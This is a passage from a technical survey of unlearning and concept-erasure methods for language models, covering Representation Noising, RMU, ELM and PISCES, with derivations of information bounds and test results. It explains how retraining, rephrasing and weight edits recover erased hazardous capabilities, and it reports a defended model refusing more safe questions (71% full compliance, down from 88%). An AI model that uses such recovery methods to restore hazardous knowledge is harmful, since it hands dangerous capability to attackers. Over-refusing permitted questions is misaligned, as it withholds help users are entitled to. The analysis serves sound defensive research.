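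The main experiments used 10,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The noise and ascent losses were computed at every layer, excluding tokens that the two versions share. The weights were α = 1 and β = 0.001, and the logarithm of the ascent loss was used to keep it from dominating.

In their theory, Rosati and colleagues use the mutual information I(X; Z) between the text X and its activations Z, which is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. They use it in two separate arguments, one about how hard the model is to retrain and one about the noise loss.

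The argument about retraining starts from an approximate formula for the probability that training leads from initial weights θ₀ to weights θ* with the lowest loss L on harmful text:

probability ≈ exp(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)) · reachability.

Reachability is lower when the gradients along the way are larger. Rosati and colleagues' theorem states that the initial weights with the lowest I(X; Z) also minimise this probability. The proof runs roughly as follows:

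1. The output Y depends on X only through Z, so I(X; Y) cannot exceed I(X; Z). Lowering I(X; Z) therefore limits how much the output can depend on the text.
2. By an earlier theorem, raising the loss on harmful text lowers I(Z; Y). The proof assumes that the converse also holds, so that less information means a higher loss.
3. A higher initial loss is supposed to mean larger gradients and a longer way to go, and so a lower probability of reaching θ*.

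Step 3 does not follow, because the loss can be high on a plateau where gradients are small. The exponential factor in the formula also moves in the wrong direction. If L(θ*) is 1, raising L(θ₀) from 2 to 5 increases that factor from about 2.7 to about 55. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge simplifying the formula by dropping the randomness of training and a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. But the sign is a separate problem, so the theorem does not establish that the defence works.

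### A zero distance from noise

The argument for the noise loss is sound in its original form. Take one text x and let P(Z | X = x) be the distribution of its activations. If this distribution is N(0, I) for every x, Z cannot reveal which text the model received. More generally,

I(X; Z) ≤ average over x of KL( P(Z | X = x) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

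A language model, however, normally computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so P(Z | X = x) is a single point and its divergence from a Gaussian is infinite. The implementation therefore pools the activations from all the harmful texts in a batch and compares the pool's distribution with noise. That distribution can match the noise exactly even if each text can still be identified from its activations.

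For example, let X be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and let the encoder output Z = Φ⁻¹(X), the normal quantile of X. Then

P(Z ≤ z) = P(X ≤ Φ(z)) = Φ(z),

so Z is exactly Gaussian. Its MMD from Gaussian noise is zero, and so is every other IPM. But X = Φ(Z), so anyone who has Z can calculate X. An input of 0.975 becomes 1.96, and applying Φ turns it back into 0.975.

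Suppose X encodes a four-choice question whose answer is A when X is below 0.25, B from 0.25 to 0.5, C from 0.5 to 0.75, and D above 0.75. A predictor that compares Z with −0.67, 0 and 0.67 answers correctly every time, even though the noise loss is as low as it can be.

The pooled MMD gives a valid bound on how much the average of any function in the kernel's unit ball can differ between harmful text and noise. This bound does not limit recovery of the answers. To limit that, the developer would have to compare texts that have different answers, for example by measuring the distance from noise separately for each answer. If each distance is at most ε, the triangle inequality implies that the activation distributions for any two answers are within 2ε of each other. The pooled loss also does not hide whether a text is harmful, because it moves only the activations on harmful text towards noise.

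### How well the defence held

The method worked well against the first attacks Rosati and colleagues tried. They retrained Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original model scored 0.05 before any attack. The table shows three of the six attacks.

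| Defence | 1,000 examples, rate 3 · 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3 · 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 8 · 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More training to refuse | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Stability and ascent losses only | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Representation Noising | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Across all six attacks, the defended model scored 0.08 to 0.13 and the undefended one 0.47 to 0.74. The developer and the attacker used the same examples here, which favours the defence. When Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm out of the defence and attacked with those, the defended model still scored at most 0.14.

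General ability barely changed, with MMLU falling from 46% to 45%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data. But it became more cautious, fully complying with 71% of safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

The noise loss helped only when combined with the ascent loss. Without the ascent loss, the scores after three attacks were 0.77, 0.76 and 0.74, no better than with no defence. Without the noise loss, the score after the strongest of these attacks was 0.71, compared with 0.12 when both losses were used. The quantile example would lead us to expect the noise loss to fail on its own. Rosati and colleagues offer another possible reason, that noising alone may make the representations more compact and so easier to learn from.

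They also tested where in the network the defence acts, by freezing some of the 32 layers while training it.

| Layers frozen during defence | 1,000 examples, rate 3 · 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3 · 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, rate 6 · 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defence needs to change the early layers, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that it works by removing harmful information throughout the network. The result is also consistent with a defence that only makes the early layers hard to retrain.

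The probe results support the second explanation. Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless examples using their average activations at each layer. With β = 4, the defence significantly lowered the probes' accuracy. With β = 0.001, the setting used for the main results, average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than for the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. The model that resisted retraining so well therefore kept nearly all the information about harmfulness that a linear probe could use. The probes did not test whether the activations still contained the content of the harmful answers.

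Stronger attacks succeeded. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 3 · 10⁻⁴, the score rose to 0.74. Results also depended on the random seed. The erasure held with one seed through three passes over the attack data at a learning rate of 8 · 10⁻⁵, but failed with another after a single pass. The main tables report results from only one seed.

The defence also failed on unfamiliar material. An attack with 100 questions from HEX-PHI, a different collection of harmful questions, raised the score to 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the defence lowered the score after the HEX-PHI attack to 0.01. A developer would therefore need examples from every domain that an attacker might use. A defence built on BeaverTails gave almost no protection against training on toxic text, and at the lowest learning rate it did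 worse than no defence.

### Comparing each input with the target

In *Representation Unlearning*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) avoid the problem of pooling inputs by comparing each one with the target separately. They keep the model frozen and train a small function f on the activations of its second-to-last layer. Their aim is to make the model forget particular training examples or whole classes, not hazardous knowledge, but the mathematics applies more widely.

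The loss for an example to be kept is half the squared distance between f(z) and z. The loss for an example to be forgotten is half the average squared distance between f(z) and the activations of examples drawn from the whole dataset. Almudévar and Ortega derive this forget loss as an upper bound on the mutual information between the forgotten input and f(z) with Gaussian noise of variance 1 added.

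They describe the result as making forgotten examples indistinguishable from the general population, but the squared distance has a different effect. For any vector a,

average of ‖z − a‖² over the population = ‖a − population mean‖² + the population's total variance.

The loss is therefore lowest when f sends every forgotten example to the population mean. All forgotten examples then share one vector, as under a perfect fit with RMU, so the vector retains no information about the individual example. The bound is always at least half the total variance. With 4,096 dimensions of variance 1, it would be at least 2,048 even when the true mutual information is 0.

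Comparing f(z) with a single Gaussian centred on the mean removes the leftover term and gives the tighter bound ½ · average of ‖f(z) − mean‖². The same calculation works for RMU, with c · u in place of the mean. Both bounds hold only if the noise is actually added. Noise of variance 1 makes two vectors 0.02 apart almost impossible to distinguish, but they are easy to distinguish without it. Language models normally pass on their activations without noise, so a small bound gives no protection against a steep predictor.

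### Matching the model's outputs

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) sets a target for the model's outputs instead of its activations. Its method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), uses the original model as its own classifier. ELM runs the model on a hazardous text twice, once after a prefix that presents the writer as an expert and once after a prefix that presents the writer as a novice. Tokens that are more likely after the expert prefix probably express the knowledge to be erased.

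Let P(t) be the original model's probability that the next token is t. ELM's target is

P_target(t) ∝ P(t) · ( P(t | novice) / P(t | expert) )^η,

where η sets the strength. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the correct one has probability 0.6 without a prefix, 0.8 after the expert prefix and 0.4 after the novice prefix. With η = 1, the weights are 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 for the correct token and 0.4 · 3 = 1.2 for the other, so the target gives the correct token a probability of 0.2.

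If the prefixes don't affect a token's relative probability, the target leaves it unchanged, so the method depends on the original model's predictions changing with the expertise a prefix describes. The target can also make the correct token less likely than the wrong one, as in the two-token example. A user who knows about the erasure could then find the correct token by choosing the less likely one, just as reversing a discriminator's guesses can reveal a concept.

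ELM trains low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights, in the early layers. The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the retrained model's predictions and the target distribution on hazardous text. A retain loss keeps predictions on other text close to the original model's. Smaller models also need a fluency loss, which trains them on text generated from the target distribution.

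The quantile example does not apply to ELM, because ELM compares distributions separately for each piece of preceding text. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the KL divergence from the target is 0.02 after some text, the probability of any set of next tokens is within √(0.02/2) = 0.1 of its target. This bound would limit what someone who sees only the outputs can learn from that prompt, but not what a probe can find in the activations or what further training can restore. It covers only prompts on which the fit is close.

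Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM against RMU and Representation Noising on WMDP.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| | Representation Noising | 29.7% | 37.7% | 53.3% |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
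| | Representation Noising | 59.9% | 44.1% | 60.1% |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
| | ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% |

ELM's clearest advantage on Zephyr-7B was fluency. Gandikota and colleagues used a second model to measure the perplexity of the text generated in response to hazardous prompts. Perplexity was 6.0 for the original model, 10.9 after ELM and about 25 after either of the other methods.

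Representation Noising did poorly on Llama, but it was designed to resist retraining, not to lower WMDP scores. RMU's weak result on Llama may partly reflect its settings. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) combined RMU with another technique on Llama-3.1-8B, and the model scored 28.0% on a filtered set of the cybersecurity questions and 64.1% on MMLU.

*FADE* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also matches outputs, but for image generators, and it returns to the adversarial game. The generator receives pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they name the concept, such as "airplane", and a discriminator guesses from the image which prompt produced it. Fu and colleagues claim that at the game's optimum, with an ideal discriminator, the image is independent of whether the prompt named the concept.

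This is an equilibrium result like the one for *TEA*, but for images instead of text representations. It covers only images generated from the two sets of training prompts with the current weights, so it doesn't extend to an unusual description of an aeroplane, further training or the generator's internal activations. Independence alone doesn't mean that the concept is gone, since a generator that drew an aeroplane for every prompt would also satisfy it. To rule this out, Fu and colleagues rely on neutral prompts rarely producing the concept.

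They also use the discriminator's accuracy to cap the total variation distance between the two sets of images. An accuracy of 55% gives a cap of 0.1, but this cap may not hold, because a better discriminator than the one they trained may exist. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, recognition models found the erased concept in at most 0.5% of images, compared with 95% to 99% before erasure.

### Other methods from 2025 and 2026

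Some newer methods use a discriminator or compare representations without matching two distributions. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a contrastive loss to an existing unlearning method. The loss pulls some pairs of representations together and pushes others apart. Adding it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 28.9% to 26.0%. On the paper's combined score for erasure and general ability, the method got 0.674 and RMU got 0.677.

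*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes PARS, which trains the language model against a probe of its hidden states. PARS outperformed the methods it was compared with, including in tests with jailbreaks and further training. As with any trained discriminator, the probe's score is only a lower bound on what the best probe could recover.

In *Learning What to Forget*, Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a discriminator to choose which training examples to delete. The discriminator learns to distinguish the representations of unwanted text from those of other text. Before retraining or unlearning, the developer deletes the unwanted examples that it identifies most confidently. They prove that, for a given number of deletions, an ideal discriminator selects the best examples to delete, where the goal is to leave data that is far from the unwanted distribution and close to the wanted one. The guarantee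 therefore applies to the training data, not to what a model trained on it can do.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) present PISCES in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. The method breaks weight vectors down into interpretable features, finds the ones associated with a concept and reverses them. It does not match distributions, so an IPM has no pair to compare. The researchers tested it on Gemma-2-2B with concepts such as Harry Potter and guns, using open questions instead of multiple choice. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

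| Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% |
| PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |

ELM erased the concepts almost as thoroughly as PISCES, but it cut the model's accuracy on similar subjects by nearly half, a loss that the MMLU score barely reflects.

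## Whether a bound on a concept is a bound on a capability

Let S be the *domain* of a question, hazardous or benign, Y its correct answer, and Z the model's representation of the question. If the groups are the two domains, the bounds limit how well a predictor can recognise a hazardous question, but the danger comes from a predictor that can answer one.

Examples and bounds without a named source are original derivations, not published results.

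### Hiding the domain and losing the answers

Suppose every question has a yes or no answer, both answers are equally common in each domain, and the encoder outputs Z = 1 for yes and Z = 0 for no. Z then has the same distribution in both domains, so every IPM between the domains is zero. But the predictor f(z) = z answers every hazardous question correctly. A developer who trained this encoder against a domain discriminator would get a perfect score without removing any hazardous capability.

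Now suppose Z is 1 for every hazardous question and 0 for every benign one. The total variation distance between the domains is 1, the maximum, but Z contains no information about the answers, so no predictor can do better than 50%. This encoder also loses the benign answers, but the developer can keep them by adding a second number that records the answer to each benign question and is always 0 for hazardous ones.

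| Contents of Z | Total variation between domains | Best accuracy, hazardous | Best accuracy, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The domain and the answer | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| The domain, and the answer if benign | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| The answer if benign, an unrelated coin flip if hazardous | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Hiding the domain is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for removing the hazardous answers. RMU is designed to produce something like the third row by pushing hazardous activations towards a single distant point. Hiding the domain would also achieve little on its own, because the person who types a hazardous question usually knows it is hazardous.

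Researchers in transfer learning train networks to hide which domain an input came from, so that a capability learned in one domain carries over to another. Ganin and colleagues trained a network on plain handwritten digits, and it recognised 52% of digits blended into colour photographs. When they also trained it against a domain discriminator, using the blended images without their labels, it recognised 77%. The method failed on a harder pair of domains, where a network trained on handwritten digits stayed at about 25% on photographs of house numbers.

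Their method builds on a theorem of Ben-David and colleagues about when such a transfer works. For a yes-or-no predictor h, we can write a version of it as

error on hazardous questions ≤ error on benign questions + IPM + λ,

where λ is the lowest total error, benign plus hazardous, that any single predictor can reach from Z. V must contain the function that is 1 wherever h and this best predictor disagree. The proof has three steps:

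1. If h gets a hazardous question wrong, then either the best predictor is also wrong or the two disagree.
2. They disagree at most ε more often on hazardous questions than on benign ones, where ε is the IPM between the domains.
3. On benign questions they disagree only when one of them is wrong.

Suppose h is wrong on 10% of benign questions, the IPM is 0.05 and λ is 0.12. Then h is wrong on at most 27% of hazardous questions, so it answers at least 73% correctly. Lowering the IPM while λ stays the same raises this guaranteed minimum, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

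However, λ can change during erasure. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which it rises from 0 to 1. To adapt it to this setting, suppose each question is a number. Benign questions are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the answer is yes above −0.5. Hazardous questions are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the answer is yes below 1.5. A single rule, yes between −0.5 and 1.5, answers every question correctly. The encoder adds 1 to benign numbers and subtracts 1 from hazardous ones, so both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every IPM between them is zero. The benign answer is now yes above 0.5, and the hazardous answer is yes below 0.5. Any rule that gives the correct answer for a value of Z in one domain gives the wrong answer for it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1.

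The benign rule has 0% accuracy on hazardous questions, so anyone who reverses it answers every one correctly. One hazardous question with a known answer is enough to show that the rule needs reversing. A developer who tested only the original rule might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

If the answers are distributed differently in the two domains, hiding the domain forces some errors, as Zhao and Gordon's inequality implies and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) also notes. These errors offer a developer little protection, because they may all fall on benign questions, and someone interested only in hazardous questions can train a separate predictor for those.

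### A bound on the answers themselves

To limit recovery of the answers, the developer should compare representations of hazardous questions that have different correct answers. Suppose there are k equally likely answers, and the IPM between the representations for any two of them is at most ε. Then a predictor's accuracy is at most

1/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ε,

provided that V contains the *indicator* of each answer, the function gⱼ that is 1 when the predictor chooses answer j and 0 otherwise. For four answers and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.25 + 0.075, or 32.5%.

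Write Eⱼ for the average over questions whose correct answer is j.

1. The answers are equally likely, so the accuracy is the average of E₁[g₁], E₂[g₂], …, Eₖ[gₖ].
2. Each gⱼ belongs to V, so Eⱼ[gⱼ] ≤ E₁[gⱼ] + ε for every j from 2 to k.
3. The sum of the k terms in step 1 is therefore at most E₁[g₁] + … + E₁[gₖ] + (k − 1) · ε.
4. The predictor always chooses exactly one answer, so E₁[g₁] + … + E₁[gₖ] = 1. Dividing by k gives the limit.

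If the answers are not equally likely, the same proof gives a limit of q + (1 − q) · ε, where q is the share of the most common answer and that answer replaces answer 1 in the proof.

No smaller limit holds in general. Suppose the encoder outputs the correct answer for a random 10% of questions and a blank for the rest. The total variation distance between the output distributions for any two answers is then 0.1. A predictor that reads the answer when it is present and otherwise guesses, with a 25% chance of being right, is correct 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.25 = 32.5% of the time. Like the earlier bounds, this limit applies to average accuracy, so the encoder may still completely reveal the answers to some individual questions.

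*Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) proves a closely related result in computer security. An attacker sees a system's noisy output, such as a blurred location, and guesses the secret behind it. Even the best possible attacker's error rate, divided by the error rate of guessing without the output, is at least one minus the largest total variation distance between the outputs for any two secrets. With four equally likely secrets and a distance of 0.1, the attacker is wrong at least 0.9 · 75% = 67.5% of the time, so it is again right at most 32.5% of the time.

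| Number of answers | Guessing | Limit at ε = 0.01 | Limit at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 4 | 25% | 25.8% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

With two possible answers, this is the earlier bound on balanced accuracy. As the number of answers grows, the bound approaches ε, which can be far above chance. Even if ε is only 0.1, an attacker choosing among 1,000 compounds could be right about 100 times as often as by guessing.

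The condition on indicators excludes some simple predictors. A linear probe for four-choice questions usually computes four linear scores and picks the highest. It picks A where A's score beats the other three, and one linear threshold generally cannot describe that region. A sigmoid IPM of 0.1 between every pair of answers therefore does not limit the probe to 32.5% accuracy. It does give a weaker limit, because the rule "A scores higher than B" is a linear threshold. For any two answers, the probe's accuracy on questions with the first answer and its accuracy on questions with the second add up to at most 1 + ε. Averaging over all pairs limits its overall accuracy to (1 + ε)/2, or 55%, though a better proof might lower this figure.

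The formula also gives a minimum ε for an observed accuracy. After RMU, Zephyr-7B still answered 31.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. If each of the four letters is the correct answer equally often and V contains the indicators that the model's remaining layers compute, then ε must be at least (0.312 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.08. For the original model, which scored 63.7%, the minimum is about 0.52.

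### What the answer bound leaves out

The bound requires the developer to choose in advance a population of questions with known answers. An attacker may ask questions outside that population, including ones whose answers the developer doesn't know. A bound measured on the WMDP benchmark would also be limited to questions related to the dangerous material and would leave out the ones that matter most.

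A short list of questions also gives an imprecise estimate. If the 3,668 questions in WMDP's conference version are spread evenly over the four answer letters, each letter has 917. With groups of that size, the earlier sampling inequality for the ReLU IPM gives a margin of about 0.25 at 95% confidence, which is larger than the ε of 0.1 in the example.

A limit on the accuracy of single answers also doesn't determine how well a model can help with a long task. Suppose two encoders each give an attacker 32.5% accuracy on four-choice questions. The first reveals the answer to a random tenth of questions, chosen independently, while the second reveals every answer in a random tenth of conversations and none in the rest. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, the attacker completes it about twice in ten billion attempts with the first encoder and about once in ten with the second.

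An attacker can also defeat a limit that holds for one attempt by trying repeatedly. Suppose an attacker rephrases a question 20 times, and each version independently has a 10% chance of revealing the answer. The attacker then has an 88% chance of seeing the answer at least once. Guessing in the remaining cases raises the accuracy to 91%.

Free text adds a further problem because the model's output becomes part of its input. A model that cannot answer a question in one pass may write intermediate steps and use them to produce later tokens. The representations in these later passes come from texts that were not on the developer's list. Complete answers also don't fit into k groups, because they can have many acceptable wordings and be partly correct. The developer would have to define a score for whole answers and bound that instead.

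Every bound on Z assumes a frozen encoder. Suppose the developer multiplies the activations on hazardous text by a number w and sets w to 0. Every hazardous question then has the same representation, so ε is zero and no predictor can beat guessing. But anyone who has the weights can set w back to 1 and recover the original activations.

An attacker who retrains only the layers after Z is building a predictor on a frozen representation, so the bound holds if V contains that predictor. Retraining the layers before Z produces a new encoder and a new representation, Z′. Z′ is computed from the question, not from Z, so the ε measured on Z does not limit what can be recovered from Z′. The developer could measure ε again for Z′, but only after learning which weights the attacker chose, and an attacker who has the released weights can change them to any values.

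### When the question already determines the answer

A multiple-choice question with one correct answer determines that answer, just as an encrypted message and its key determine the original text. The person asking already has the question, so a capable model adds the processing or the stored facts needed to get from the question to the answer.

The representation may also determine the answer, even if the model can't produce it. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different token sequences give different hidden states under conditions that GPT-2 meets. Each set of hidden states therefore belongs to a single text, although finding that text efficiently may be hard. Earlier work that the 2025 paper cites proved the same result for transformers with random weights.

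The strictest version of the answer bound is useless for models that give every question its own representation. No representation then belongs to two different answers, so the total variation distance between answers is 1 and the accuracy limit is 100%, even for an untrained model that can't answer anything. Erasure could bring the distance below 1 only by giving questions with different answers exactly the same activations, or by adding noise.

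Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem when they used probes to study grammar in BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. BERT's vectors are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. If every sentence has its own vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easily a predictor can extract information. They also argue that, in terms of information, a probe that finds a property in the representation is no different from one that learns the task itself.

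When a probe is used to test a model for hazardous knowledge, it is easy to credit the model with what the probe has learned. A probe large enough to memorise every question and answer in the WMDP benchmark could score 100% on them using an untrained model's activations. Testing on held-out questions, as Li and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a limited set of predictors. Call this set F. For each question, a predictor f assigns a probability f(Y | Z) to the correct answer. Xu and colleagues compare the best predictor that sees Z with the best one that doesn't:

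H_F(Y | Z) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | Z) over f in F,

I_F(Z → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | Z).

H_F(Y) is the lowest average loss when the predictor has no input. The *usable information* in Z about Y, I_F, is the amount by which access to Z lowers that loss, measured in bits. F must allow its predictors to ignore Z, so usable information is never negative. If F contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If F contains only linear predictors, usable information is zero exactly when no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness.

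Processing Z cannot increase the Shannon information it carries about the concept. For any function t, a predictor that uses t(Z) can't outperform every predictor that uses Z, because a predictor given Z can compute t(Z) first. This argument fails when F is limited, because F may contain f but not the composition f∘t.

The parity of a string of 101 signs shows the difference between Shannon information and usable information. The string contains one bit of Shannon information about its parity, but no usable information for linear predictors. Once someone has multiplied the signs together, a linear predictor can read the parity from the product, so the usable information rises to one bit while the Shannon information stays the same.

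Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a public-key system. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the message from the encrypted text and the public key, so the original and encrypted versions contain the same Shannon information about any topic. But ordinary language-processing programs can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes processing like decryption as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

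Other predictors may still recover a concept that the discriminator cannot, because adversarial erasure lowers the usable information for the discriminator's own class of functions. Xu and colleagues trained encoders against one class of neural networks and then tried to recover the concept with other classes on three fairness datasets. The erasure usually worked best against the class used in training and failed against different ones.

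*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to what a model learns. Its motivating example is AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. The rules and the training program are short, so classical theory assigns little information to the result, yet the trained network stores megabytes of strategy. The paper proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

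In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the outcome of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of 64 cells that changes according to a fixed rule. The starting row fully determines the outcome under each rule, but how well the models could compute it depended greatly on the rule. With one rule, they quickly learned to predict as well as possible. With another, they made no progress, and with a third they kept improving with more computation.

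Hazardous knowledge includes facts as well as methods of reasoning. A model cannot work out the name of a reagent it has never learned about from the text of a question alone. But if it has learned the name, that fact is stored in its weights, like AlphaZero's strategy, so removing it from one layer's activations may leave it intact elsewhere in the model.

For a model with released weights, the relevant quantity is therefore the usable information in the question X rather than in Z. Let F be the set of predictors an attacker could build from the weights with a given amount of data and computation. Erasure works against that attacker if I_F(X → Y) is small. Nobody can search the whole of F, so a developer has to train attackers and measure their success. As with discriminators, this gives only a lower bound on I_F(X → Y).

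### Where the guarantee does carry over

The bounds apply to a capability when an outsider receives only activations from a frozen model, for a fixed set of questions. For example, a company might keep its weights private and share one layer's output with a research partner. The proof of the bound from Kim and colleagues doesn't require the groups to be women and men, so the company can group questions by their answers instead.

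A certificate for a concept can also bound a capability. If the company sorts the activations into a few cells and releases only the cell number, many questions share each cell, and the representation no longer determines the question. FARE's certificate, extended to several answers, could then bound the accuracy of every predictor.

The guarantee assumes that the outsider doesn't have the questions. The text of a question can replace the coin in the earlier coin-flipping encoder. Suppose half of the questions with each answer have an odd number of letters, and the encoder outputs the yes-or-no answer as Z, reversed for those questions. Every IPM between the distributions of Z for the two answers is then zero, but anyone who has the question can count its letters and recover the answer from Z. This is a serious restriction, because someone who wants a hazardous answer normally has the question.

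Even then, an attacker's limited computing power can keep the answers hidden. Suppose the encoder uses a pseudorandom bit, computed from the question and a secret key, to determine whether to flip each answer. If the pseudorandom function is secure, no practical predictor without the key can do noticeably better than guessing, even with both Z and the question. An attacker with unlimited computing power could still search for the key. If the developer releases the weights, the attacker doesn't have to search, because the weights contain the key that the encoder uses to compute Z.

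Erasing only the domain can also make recovery harder. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the benign rule gives the wrong answer to every hazardous question, and an attacker needs at least one known answer to discover this. Needing one answer is a minor obstacle, but a more complicated change to the representation could require thousands, and reliable answers to hazardous questions may be hard to get.

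Making a capability harder to recover may be enough to stop some attackers, as it did in the weaker retraining attacks on Representation Noising. Rosati and colleagues count a defence as viable if an attacker would need more training steps than they are able to run.

But a small IPM does not measure how much work it takes to restore the capability. The example with w has an IPM of zero and takes one edit to undo. Conversely, a developer can slow retraining without changing any of the model's outputs. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* by enlarging parts of some weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the effect. They prove that this slows training when nobody is trying to get around it, but that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by making the model larger, with the increase in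 size growing only linearly.

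## What tests of erased capabilities have found

RMU pushes a model's activations on hazardous text towards one fixed vector. After RMU, linear probes could barely identify the right answers to WMDP questions, but further training of such models restored most of the lost accuracy. These results are compatible because further training changes what the model computes, and the probes tested only the frozen model.

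### Probes on frozen activations

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether a model's activations still reveal which texts it was supposed to forget. The study applied five unlearning algorithms to versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with seven to nine billion parameters. Its main dataset, TOFU, contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all 200 in extra training, and the algorithm then tries to remove what it learned about some of them.

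Linear probes on the activations at one layer could still detect whether a text belonged to the forgotten data after unlearning with any of the main algorithms. To measure how much of this signal came from the original model, Goel and colleagues trained one probe on the original model's final layer and another on the unlearned model's, and penalised disagreement between them. The information that both probes extract, which they call *residual knowledge*, cannot exceed one bit.

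| Algorithm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retraining without the forgotten authors | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, and gradient difference also lowers the loss on text to be kept. NPO and SimNPO treat the answers to be forgotten as dispreferred responses. The control, in the last row, suggests that the groups could not be told apart by the wording of the texts, so the larger values reflect what the models had learned from the texts.

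The exact sizes are less reliable. Residual knowledge and the information found only in the original model should add up to all the information in the original model, which does not depend on the unlearning algorithm. For Llama, however, they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 bits with RMU.

Detecting membership in the forgotten data, like detecting a question's domain, does not show that the model kept the capability. A probe can detect that a question is about a forgotten author even if the model cannot answer it. Goel and colleagues treat membership as sensitive in itself because they are concerned with people who ask a company to delete their data. They also found that, across models and algorithms, residual knowledge correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of attempts to restore the forgotten data by further training, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership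 test that uses only the model's outputs.

### Comparison with retrained models

The most natural reference for an erased model is one trained from scratch without the material. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made this comparison using image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain many times. They removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained ten reference models without that class.

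They compared representations using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models arrange the same images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. They also trained some of the models further on five images of the removed class, and counted how many epochs (passes over the training data) each model took to recognise 90% of new images of that class.

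| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | CKA with retrained models | Epochs to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3) |
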